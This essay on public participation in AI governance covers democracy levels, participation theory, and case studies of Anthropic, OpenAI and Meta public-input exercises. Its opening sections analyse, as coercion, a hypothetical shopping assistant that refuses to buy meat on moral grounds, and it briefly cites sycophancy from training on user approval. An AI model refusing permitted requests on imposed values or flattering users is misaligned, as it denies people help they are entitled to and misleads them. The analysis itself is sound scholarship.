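If the assistant coerces anyone, it is really the developer who does so, through the assistant. Coercion can be indirect, as when an abusive partner limits what someone can do with her bank account. But whether the refusal is coercive depends on whether the user can easily turn to another assistant or a butcher. If she can, she is no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket. The assistant behaves the same either way, so nobody can tell from the model alone whether it is coercive.

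Having several assistants to choose from may not be enough. If five companies all train their assistants to refuse requests for meat, a user who wants meat for dinner can't get help by switching between them. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against AI systems with overly uniform values as well as against monopolies. Switching also has to be practical. Ovadya and colleagues note that AI systems often don't work with one another, which makes it hard to leave one that is built into a device or service.

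Suppose, then, that there is no real alternative and the refusal is coercive. Coercion normally needs a justification, and the developer cannot prove that eating meat is wrong. It may seem odd to be sure that coercion is wrong when we are so uncertain about morality, but Steingrüber and Baum think this tension can be resolved because people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others. Someone might be unsure about the moral status of pigs but confident that a software company shouldn't control her diet.

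The developer might also appeal to the rule that weighs each moral view by its probability. Under that rule, even a small chance that eating meat is gravely wrong could count in favour of refusing. But this justification is only as strong as the case for the rule, and the user may have good reasons to reject the rule.

Using a vote to justify the refusal instead raises the bootstrapping problem, because somebody has to decide how to hold the vote. Livestock farmers have a stake in the result even if they never use the assistant, and it isn't obvious whether they should have a vote. It also isn't obvious that a bare majority should be able to decide what everyone else eats. A second vote could settle these questions, but it would need rules of its own. This regress is a problem for anyone who thinks that only a vote can make a rule legitimate. It isn't a reason to let experts decide instead,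 since somebody also has to decide who the relevant experts are.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that any agreement will cover too little to provide a usable rule. Users might all agree that the assistant should not buy stolen or contaminated meat, but this doesn't settle whether it may refuse to buy a chicken. Someone has to add to what everyone accepts, and the additions may coerce the people who reject them. This objection is strongest against processes that seek consensus. A majority vote can produce a detailed rule despite disagreement, but the people who lose have to accept the rule because the procedure was fair, and they may dispute that too.

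The claim that experts cannot prevent the coercion looks like the weakest of the four. If there are always several assistants with different values, experts can choose each one's values without forcing anyone to live by rules they reject. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert judgment and public input may each be insufficient alone, and that for some uses the best arrangement may combine both with safeguards against monopoly.

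This is a good argument against requiring a vote on every AI product. But keeping the market open, probably against the wishes of the largest company, calls for a public decision of a different kind. Competition also doesn't help a farmer who loses her living because most shoppers are happy with an assistant that refuses to buy meat.

### Ignorance and moral error

Himmelreich's charge of moral myopia resembles a much older complaint about democracy, that majorities are often wrong. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a version of this complaint in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, arguing that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences because those preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. In their view, an AI should instead aim at competence, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values could still shape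 its language and conventions, and settle the many trade-offs that respect those limits.

Kazeev and Phan give examples of ordinary ignorance, such as surveys in rich countries where the median respondent underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. They also cite evidence that models trained on users' approval become sycophantic, agreeing with people who are wrong. Finally, they point to places where bribery is a normal way to get things done, and argue that a model faithful to local values would come under pressure to help with the bribes.

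The evidence about sycophancy counts more against treating users' reactions as votes than against asking people to deliberate. Kazeev and Phan say that people want accuracy and honesty when they reflect on it, and that the problem is what they reward during a conversation. A panel with several weekends to think might well choose the same limits. Kazeev and Phan would answer that people whose values violate the limits may write those values into the agreement. No procedure can rule that out, which is a reason to put some rights and duties outside a panel's control. But executives and moral philosophers make mistakes too. Steingrüber and Baum say that a defender of democracy has to estimate how biased the experts are and show that the public would not run the same risk.

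Fixed limits also leave much undecided. Kazeev and Phan would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and they admit that how strictly to enforce honesty depends partly on what users will tolerate. They also accept that people can legitimately disagree about whether educational advice should aim at higher earnings, personal autonomy or civic cohesion. In the persuasion case, their limits would stop the model from lying about vaccines but wouldn't determine what it should do when a user mentions that she isn't planning to vote.

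The public's lack of technical knowledge is a separate problem. One reply is that legitimate power requires accepting inefficient or inaccurate decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt think this is sound in theory but doesn't take the objection seriously enough, since companies tend to ignore moral demands that cost too much. They prefer to divide the work as in insurance, where public bodies set the limits and insurers work out the premiums. For the shopping assistant, the public might require the company to announce any moral refusals in advance and to leave people another way to order food. The public could decide both points without understanding how the company trained the model.

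Limits can't always be separated from technical details. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves complained that, with COMPAS, outside specialists had ended up making policy. If a legislature requires only that a risk score be "accurate", the engineers will decide how many people to jail wrongly to prevent one more crime. The public's limits therefore have to cover such trade-offs, and the experts have to describe the trade-offs in terms that other people can judge.

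Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts and laypeople could also share a single decision. The public might list the reasons that matter, such as animal suffering, family traditions and the price of food, and experts might then add reasons the public had missed. Experts could also have a veto over particular reasons, which might catch errors, but the decision would belong less to the public the more they used it.

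### Three conditions for handing over a decision

Ovadya and colleagues don't want to put everything to a public process. They think that people should ideally make most decisions about their own use of AI for themselves. In their view, the moral case for a company or government to hand over a decision is stronger when three conditions hold:

- The decision has costs or benefits for third parties that the decision-maker does not share.
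- The people it affects cannot easily or reasonably opt out.
- The effects are substantial enough to make up for the cost of a democratic process.

They offer these as a rough guide, and accept that people will disagree about which decisions qualify.

A company deciding whether its chatbot's replies should be chatty or brief by default doesn't need anyone's authority to choose. The choice affects hardly anyone except the user, who can change the setting or try another chatbot. Bringing 1,000 people together for several weekends to decide would probably be a greater burden than a wrong choice. The company might still survey its customers about what they like.

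Now suppose the same company has to decide which safety tests a new model must pass before release. The model is very good at finding security holes in software, and its safeguards block most but not all attempts to misuse it. Releasing it early earns the company revenue. But if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer much of the harm, and they cannot avoid it by refusing to use the chatbot or choosing a competitor's. The harm could easily exceed the cost of even an elaborate public process. Ovadya and colleagues include safety thresholds for increasingly capable models among the decisions that may plausibly meet their conditions.

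Under the insurance approach, the public would decide how much risk to accept and for what benefits, while security specialists would design and run the tests. Delay could also do harm, because the hospital's own engineers might use the AI model to find and repair the same security holes. The company could reduce the delay by asking the public before the model was ready.

A decision about tone can also be more serious than it looks. Ovadya and colleagues mention large changes to models that many people have come to depend on economically or emotionally. If a company changes a chatbot's personality, someone who has talked to that chatbot every evening for two years may find that no other product replaces it, and the company doesn't share her loss.

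Somebody therefore has to judge whether the conditions hold in each case. If the company does this, it has an interest in concluding that the effects are small and that its users can go elsewhere.

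## What separates consulting people from giving them influence?

Suppose the company decides that its persuasion rule affects too many people for it to decide alone, and convenes the 1,000. They can spend several weekends listening to doctors and campaigners, arguing and voting, without changing anything. In the late 1960s, when "participation" became a political slogan, people complained of a similar problem in factories and poor neighbourhoods, and two writers tried to work out what was missing.

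### Being heard and having the final say

In *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, the political theorist Carole Pateman (1970) complained that writers on management used "participation" for almost any meeting that workers attended. She called some of these meetings pseudo-participation, in which managers have already decided and hold a discussion to get workers to accept the decision. In partial participation, workers and managers influence each other, as when a union bargains over wages, but managers keep the final power to decide. Full participation requires every member of the body that decides to have equal power over the outcome.

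If the company has already trained its model to win arguments and convenes the 1,000 to get users to put up with it, the panel is pseudo-participation. If the 620 talk the executives out of a rule they were about to adopt, the participation is partial, because the panel influenced a decision that the executives still made. The members may not notice the difference, because Pateman found that even pseudo-participation seemed to make workers more confident.

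Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks American anti-poverty and urban-renewal programmes on eight rungs, by how far citizens could determine the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can get information and give their views, and a few may even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have power only on the top three rungs: partnership, where they negotiate with officials; delegated power, where they hold most of the decision-making seats; and citizen control, where they run the programme.

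Consultation fails, in her view, when officials offer nothing else, because people then have no assurance that anyone will take their ideas into account. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about 300 mostly hostile residents wanted to know why they had not helped draw up a funding proposal. The officials responded by calling a vote on each item, starting with whether people favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents eventually demanded control of the programme.

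### From L0 to L5

The Democracy Levels, which Ovadya and colleagues proposed for decisions about AI, also rank arrangements by how much power has moved to the public. They took the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, which measures how much of the driving the machine has taken over from the human. Each step from L0 to L5 gives the public one more role that the unilateral authority used to perform.

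At L0 the public has no role. The company writes the persuasion rule and puts it into the model.

At L1, which is consultation, the public *informs* the decision. The company chooses whether and when to convene the 1,000 and what to ask them. If they say the model should be "less pushy about politics", the company interprets what that means and decides whether to act on it.

At L2, the panel also *specifies* the decision. It must produce a rule that engineers can use as it stands, such as the one the 620 chose. The company must adopt this rule unless it amends or vetoes it under a process or criteria it fixed in advance. It might have announced that two-thirds of its board could reject a rule. If the board does nothing, the panel's rule takes effect, whereas at L1 the panel's advice would lapse.

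At L3 the panel's decision is *binding*. The company cannot veto it if it falls within the remit and is technically and legally feasible. The commitment can expire, for example after two years or once a model passes a particular test. But the company still decides whether to convene another panel, so it could hold a binding vote on a fairly harmless model and none on its successor.

L4 closes that gap by no longer letting the company decide when to convene a panel. The company commits beforehand to a binding process whenever a stated condition is met, such as each time it is about to deploy a new model. It can then no longer skip the process for the model that is best at changing people's minds.

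L5 gives the public *metagovernance*, the power to decide how decisions are made. Democratic bodies now write the condition that triggers a panel, which the company wrote under L4, and they can change it. An elected council might set the remits, panels drawn by lot might choose the rules, and a separate body might hear complaints about both. This applies within one domain, so the company could still set its prices alone.

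A company can also be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one at L2 for releasing models and L4 for the rules those models follow. The levels measure only the transfer of power. A panel that heard only from the company's sales staff would still be at L3 if its vote were binding, and the company would have to follow a badly informed rule. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately, with a questionnaire they call a system card.

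The scale makes fewer distinctions than Arnstein's ladder at the lower end. A company that reads every comment and changes its mind keeps the same formal power as one that files the comments away, so both could describe their panels as L1, even though only one panel had any effect.

### Ten decisions

Suppose the company faces ten yes-or-no decisions about persuasion, such as whether the model may bring up politics first and whether it may cite a user's past remarks against her. The public and the company agree on eight and disagree on two, and the company always follows its own view. It can truthfully say that its decisions matched the public's wishes 80 per cent of the time.

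This match is *congruence*. The public's *influence* is the number of outcomes that would change if its verdict on each decision were reversed and everything else stayed the same. Here that number is zero, because the company would have made the same ten decisions even if the public had voted the other way on all of them. The match would then have fallen from eight to two. The table compares this company with three others that have the same opinions but decide differently.

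| How the company decides | Outcomes that match the public's verdict | Outcomes that would change if the public's verdict were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| It always follows its own view | 8 | 0 |
| It follows its own view on the four decisions it cares about most, including one of the two disputes, and otherwise follows the public | 9 | 6 |
| It always does the opposite of what the public wants | 0 | 10 |
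| It always follows the public | 10 | 10 |

The first two companies have almost the same number of matches, eight and nine, but the public could have changed six outcomes at one and none at the other. The contrary company, though absurd, shows that being able to change an outcome isn't enough either. In *Democratic control*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2013) addresses this by distinguishing influence from *control*. He argues that people control a state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Someone waving his arms at a junction influences the traffic, but a police officer directing it controls it.

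Pettit also thinks control has to be secure. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he requires citizens' influence to be equally shared, effective, and "unconditioned", which roughly means that it doesn't depend on anyone else's willingness to allow it. We can test this by imagining a change in the company's view instead of the public's. Suppose the fourth company follows the public only because its chief executive believes in doing so. If a new chief executive could go back to the company's own view the next morning, the public didn't control any of the ten decisions, even though it influenced them all.

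*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes. Pettit calls this domination because she can speak freely only as long as the employer allows it. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI developers and compares them, with some hesitation, to a benevolent dictator. Maas and Moreno Inglés say participation lacks "teeth" as long as developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions count.

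Kolodny objects to inferiority, not domination, and Pettit argues that the distinction matters in practice. As Pettit reads him, inferiority depends partly on how people behave, so a more powerful person can undo it by refusing to use or endorse the power. Executives who sincerely treated the 1,000 as having the last word might then no longer rank above their users, but they would still dominate those users because they could change their minds. Pettit is defending his own theory, and Kolodny might not accept this description, but it does show that a voluntary promise from the company wouldn't prevent executives from going back on it.

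Counting reversals can miss some kinds of influence. Pateman points out that managers may never propose a wage cut because they know the union would fight it, so the union influences the decision without taking part in it. Similarly, the company's "own view" may already include a fear of public anger, in which case its view would have been different if the public had been different. The zero in the table therefore measures only the influence of the public's verdict on these ten questions, and the public may still have influenced the company in other ways.

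A company whose chatbot talks to several hundred million people could also shift their opinions before asking for them. It could then follow the public on all ten decisions and still get what it wanted. The count therefore measures the public's influence only if people formed their opinions independently of the company. *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) raises a related doubt about whether Kolodny's theory captures how interactive representation is.

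### Where influence is lost

A panel can lose influence before it meets, through the *choice of question*. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers repeatedly said they most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. Most didn't know what else they could have asked for, and she suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The company would get an equally misleading answer if it asked whether its model should argue about politics "gently" or "firmly" without mentioning that the model could stay out of politics. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that people who take part in designing AI often can't refuse the system altogether.

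Even a well-run assembly may not fully control its own agenda. Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical one in which 100 British citizens spend 60 hours on how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion. The organisers set the initial scope, and the members can propose new options only under conditions that the government imposes.

The *information supplied* to participants can do as much damage as the question they are asked. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The plan placed four in the white district and two in the black district. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot and available land. Most of the residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal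 observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer division. Company engineers could silence the panel of 1,000 in the same way, by telling its members that a stricter rule on politics would "degrade performance on factual benchmarks". The panel needs to hear from the engineers, who know things that nobody else does, but it also needs someone who can tell it whether the claim is true.

Pettit counts both agenda-setting and deception as interference with a person's choice. Agenda-setting can remove an option, and deception misrepresents one. People who have interfered in these ways can respect the vote that follows with little risk to their own aims.

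Then somebody has to summarise what people said. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 ask, in different words, that the model keep out of elections, and one asks for more jokes. If an editor removes the duplicates, the list has two entries and no longer shows which request had more support. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model, then removed duplicates and slightly reworded the rest before training. Some such editing is unavoidable. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing, accepting and rejecting principles, the exercise might have counted as L2 instead of L1. Anthropic would still have had a say, but outsiders could have checked whether it followed its rules.

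A *veto* can also take influence away. Under Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, Congress gave elected city councils the final veto over plans. The federal housing department required only that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and Arnstein says many mayors correctly saw this as a way to avoid giving residents influence. Even an unused veto can change what people propose. If the 1,000 expect the company to reject any limit on political campaigns, they may propose something milder, and the company can then report that it accepted all of the panel's proposals.

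The public can lose influence last at *implementation*. The 620 want the model to argue for a political view only when the user asks. Engineers have to decide whether "What do you think about the election?" counts as asking. If they count that, and "Hmm, I'm not sure" as well, the model can argue about politics in most conversations without anyone having overruled the panel. Binding decisions also make an exception for infeasible rules, and a company may be quick to find a rule infeasible when it would be expensive. For L3, Ovadya and colleagues want a process for judging feasibility to be established beforehand. Bachmann and colleagues go further and want the public to decide how much each group's input counts at each stage, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override the public.

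Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law require an independent person or body, trained in involving the public, to take part in the design of AI systems. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and show what they did with it. Participants could contest this account, and someone independent would check it. These measures would help most with summaries and implementation, where an outsider can compare what the panel said with what the company did. They would help less with the choice of question, because a record of how the company used people's answers doesn't show which answers it never offered them. The independent person or body would therefore need to see the question before the panel did.

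### Does only binding input count?

Arnstein calls consultation a sham when it is all that people get, and Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation has its full value only at the top of her ladder. People's influence depends on what they get to decide as well as on whether their decision is binding, since a binding decision may be about very little.

In the 1950s, workers at the Standard car company's plants in Coventry organised themselves into gangs, one with 2,000 members. Pateman reports that they decided how to do the work with virtually no supervision. She classes this as full participation at the lower level of management, and it mattered to the workers. But she also says workers can have this much power over their own tasks without the firm as a whole becoming any more democratic.

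Glacier Metal, a British company with about 3,000 employees, formally went further. Its works councils included managers and elected workers, who had to agree unanimously before any policy could change. Yet the directors kept control of investment, dividends and senior appointments, and the councils didn't usually deal with top-level policy. Managers found they could make far more changes without objections than was usual elsewhere. Pateman concludes that the arrangement mainly legitimised the managers' power.

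The AI company could do something similar by giving the 1,000 a binding vote on whether the model should say "I might be wrong" or "I could be mistaken". This would qualify as L3, or as L4 if the company held such a vote before every release, so a level means little unless we know which decisions it covers. Facebook's Oversight Board has the same division on more serious matters, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company but its opinions on general policy are only advice.

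Advice can change a good deal. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and advice and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents had no power to insist on this change, which depended on the planners' willingness to listen.

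Advice has more influence when ignoring it has consequences. In the hypothetical British assembly, the government promises to respond publicly to the main recommendations. A company could promise to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Executives who have to defend a refusal to journalists, regulators and their own staff will probably refuse only on the decisions they care about most. If four decisions in ten matter that much to them, their company resembles the second one in the table, where the public could have changed the other six outcomes without any binding vote.

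Pettit doesn't insist that every check on power be a legal one, so influence without legal force need not depend only on the company's goodwill. When discussing what protects citizens from each other, he allows that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to keep powerful people from interfering, as long as it is evident that they are enough. Similarly, the prospect of losing its best engineers or largest customers might keep a company from ignoring a panel, but a company that could give every recommendation the same stock reply without consequence would face no such check.

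A panel that worries about elections may do better with a right to a public answer on political campaigning than with a binding vote on the model's tone. But that right is least useful on the decisions where the company most wants its own way. If political campaigns would pay enough for a persuasive model, the executives will accept the embarrassment of refusing the panel's request, and only a binding vote on that issue will stop them.

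## How much influence have public-input exercises on AI had?

No leading AI company is known to have given members of the public a binding vote on how a model behaves. Several have asked the public for advice, and in a few cases it is possible to trace what they did with it. The table lists the main exercises, followed by two from outside AI in which the organisers promised to do more than listen. Ovadya and colleagues rated Anthropic's exercise, Meta's forums and its Oversight Board on their own scale, where L1 means that the public only informs a decision and L4 means that binding decisions follow automatically from a stated trigger. The other ratings are based on their definitions and what each organiser did.

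| Exercise | Who took part | What they had to do | What changed afterwards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | 1,002 Americans, roughly representative | Propose and vote on principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one clause in a deployed model | L1 |
| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023) | Ten funded teams, which found their own participants | Test ways of collecting public views on model behaviour | OpenAI continued the research, but the grants committed it to no rule | L1 at most |
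| STELA (Google DeepMind, published 2024) | Discussion groups from four under-represented communities in the US | Discuss a chatbot's answers | The researchers proposed a method | L1 at most |
| Community Forum on Generative AI (Meta, 2023) | 1,545 people in four countries | Deliberate on how chatbots should treat users | The results informed Meta's policy and product decisions | L1 |
| Public input on the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Rank possible answers to prompts | OpenAI clarified some rules and turned down or postponed two larger changes | L1 |
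| Industry-Wide Forum (Stanford and six companies, 2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Deliberate on the use of AI agents | Stanford and Meta published findings but named no product change | L1 |
| Oversight Board (Meta, since 2020) | Appointed experts | Rule on single posts and advise on policy | Meta must follow the rulings but may reject the advice | L4 for posts, L1 for policy |
| Site governance votes (Facebook, 2009–2012) | Any user who wished to vote | Choose between the old and new terms | Facebook adopted its own proposal each time | L4 above 30% turnout, L1 below |
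| Citizens' Convention for Climate (France, 2019–2020) | 150 people chosen by lottery | Propose ways to cut emissions | Parliament passed a law containing weakened versions of many proposals | Between L1 and L2 |

### One clause from 1,002 people

Anthropic's exercise came closest to letting the public write a model's rules. The company was already training its Claude models to criticise and revise their own answers against a list of principles that its staff had compiled, a method called constitutional AI. For the experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 Americans to write their own list on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

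Four of the researchers then worked together to turn the most popular statements into instructions for a model, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) record in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The team trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's to compare them. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's model showed less social bias than the other, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

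This is useful evidence against the fear that ordinary people would write bad rules. It is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic could run the experiment without changing the model it sold. But in 2024, with the release of Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle to Claude's constitution that it credited to the exercise, about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. If the participants had rejected that principle, the constitution would probably not have contained it, so the exercise had influence in the strict sense, though only on one line of a long document.

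It is unclear how much that line changed Claude's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. The influence wasn't secure either. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long, essay-like constitution, which it could do without the participants' agreement.

The Odyssean Institute, in *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*, criticises the quality of public statements such as "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits". It blames the organisers for not explaining the task or the limits of language models well enough. The first statement is useless to an engineer. But the institute also objects to a statement that the AI should "say when it doesn't know", which is a good rule. OpenAI's staff put a similar one, about expressing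 uncertainty, into their own Model Spec. The institute's stronger criticism is that participants could only help write a constitution for one stage of training and had to accept every other decision about the model.

According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the exercise also showed that different groups of people prioritized conflicting values. A list of popular statements can hide this disagreement, since a minority may strongly oppose a principle that most people like.

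Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with women and with Latino, Black and Southeast Asian participants, groups whose views AI developers had tended to overlook, rather than seeking principles that a cross-section of Americans could endorse. Participants talked through a chatbot's answers so that the researchers could learn which norms people express when they have a concrete answer in front of them. The researchers concluded that such discussions bring out views that a developer might not anticipate. That may make STELA a better way to discover objections than Anthropic's vote, but the project was research on a method, and DeepMind had not promised to apply the groups' norms to a product.

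### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

OpenAI began in 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out ways of asking the public how models should behave. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling to red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the teams faced frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants, and difficulty combining opinions on polarising issues.

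These are reasons for caution about any single survey, and a company might reasonably want to know about them before binding itself to a result. The Odyssean Institute, less charitably, says the grants looked like market research, because the teams' role was purely advisory and the work had no connection with OpenAI's decisions about what to release.

The 2025 exercise did have such a connection, at least with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes it in enough detail to follow a preference from the participant to the rule:

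1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.
2. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer was debatable. For each prompt they ranked four answers and explained their choice.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the existing Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where the public and the rules diverged.
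4. A second AI model, and separately a human researcher, proposed changes to the rules that would reduce the divergence.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

People agreed with the AI ranker about 80 per cent of the time. That figure measures agreement, not influence, and would have been the same if OpenAI had discarded people's rankings. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its remarks on "pairwise preferences" suggest, someone who ranked the answers at random would have scored 50 per cent. OpenAI also warns that the ranker had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

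The disagreements, which are more informative, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the old and new wording of one rule. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. A reader could take "general" to exclude an essay in favour of a named candidate. The new rule allows political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience, explicitly including content about a specific politician, party or campaign.

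OpenAI called changes like this clarifications, meaning that its principles already supported what participants wanted but its wording had left this unclear. Two proposals went further, and both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report that OpenAI did not adopt them. Many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched what it already intended, but postponed it for more research and product work.

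Participants changed the rules only where OpenAI agreed with them in principle, and even then the company kept control of the timing. This fits the policy OpenAI described when it published the results. It was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the model's order of authority, so the public had least influence over the rules that no user can override.

The refusal on political targeting is nevertheless easy to defend. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, and a letter that appeals to a voter's particular worries may look like the most helpful of the four. The danger arises only when somebody sends ten million such letters. OpenAI itself says the study did not ask people to consider these wider effects. But OpenAI designed the study, and it could have explained the danger to the same people and asked again. It acknowledges that it never checked its final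 proposals with them, so nobody knows whether the company overruled the public's considered opinion or only the public's first impression.

The human researcher also mattered. OpenAI reports that in one conversation the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method did not make. The company acknowledged the implication that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

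By March 2026, OpenAI said it had made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, but it counted feedback forms and published criticism together with its deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the surveys contributed. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five core values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The 2025 exercise did not oblige OpenAI to keep any sentence that the participants had prompted.

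### Meta's forums and its board

Meta has put more effort into deliberation than either of the other companies. Its Community Forums use Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford University in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page gives the number of participants in the forum on generative AI as 1,545. They came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. (Alice Siu, who helps to run the forums, gives a total of 1,500 people for that forum and a later one together, which must be too low.)

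*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that majorities were willing to let a chatbot remember past conversations and seem human, provided that it told users so. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, calls it a recurring theme that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as companies inform them properly. The finding was convenient for Meta, which was building chatbots with both features. That doesn't make it false, but it means the forum did little to test the company's willingness to listen.

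In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a similar forum about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or paying a bill. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people took part, in nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Outside academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance, so the companies did not control what participants learned.

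Participants favoured agents for low-risk, repetitive tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy and get approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, but wanted them to ask about it rather than guess from the user's location or language.

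The last of these could be awkward for a company, because it already has the data to guess with, and guessing is quicker than asking. An observer could check in a year whether the six companies' agents ask. So far neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names a product that any company changed. The questions that Meta lists, "How should AI agents be used?" and where users see the most value in them, also presuppose that people will use agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives the best argument for holding the forum anyway, that companies are already settling questions of autonomy and oversight by default. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

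The same lab has tried the method on legislation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers software that makes or supports decisions about people. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups to separate the effect of deliberation from a general shift in opinion. But the researchers organised the poll themselves, and they had no power to commit the state's legislators to anything.

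Meta's Oversight Board is the only body in the table that can regularly force an AI developer to do something, and the public doesn't choose its members. Facebook picked the first four co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to reply to the board's policy advice.

Even so, Meta's replies have sometimes been substantial. In 2022 the board published 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part. None of the L1 exercises above has a comparable record. Unlike the 503-person agents forum, which disbanded when it ended, the board is a standing body with its own staff. It can check whether Meta has kept its word and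 embarrass the company if it hasn't.

### Two stronger promises

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to claim permanent rights over users' photographs and messages. After an outcry, it withdrew the change and promised to hold a user vote on any future proposal that more than 7,000 people commented on. The result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

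| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate number of users | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 666,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against the new policy | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% against ending the votes | Ended them |

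Turnout never reached half of one per cent. To bind the company in December 2012, about 300 million people would have had to vote, more than twice as many as voted in that year's American presidential election. The required percentage stayed the same while the company grew, so the number of votes needed rose fivefold in under four years.

Facebook said that the system had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, which was probably true, since campaigners could trigger a vote by getting people to paste the same text. It could also argue that 589,000 opponents were a tiny and unusual part of a billion users. These are good reasons to use a different procedure, such as a vote by a random sample, but weaker reasons to have none. The December vote also showed that the promise was flawed whatever the turnout, because the users' right to vote was one of the terms that the company could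 propose to change.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate avoided the turnout problem by choosing its 150 members by lot to resemble the population. President Emmanuel Macron convened it after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its task was to propose how France could cut its greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. The members met over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals, which lawyers helped them draft.

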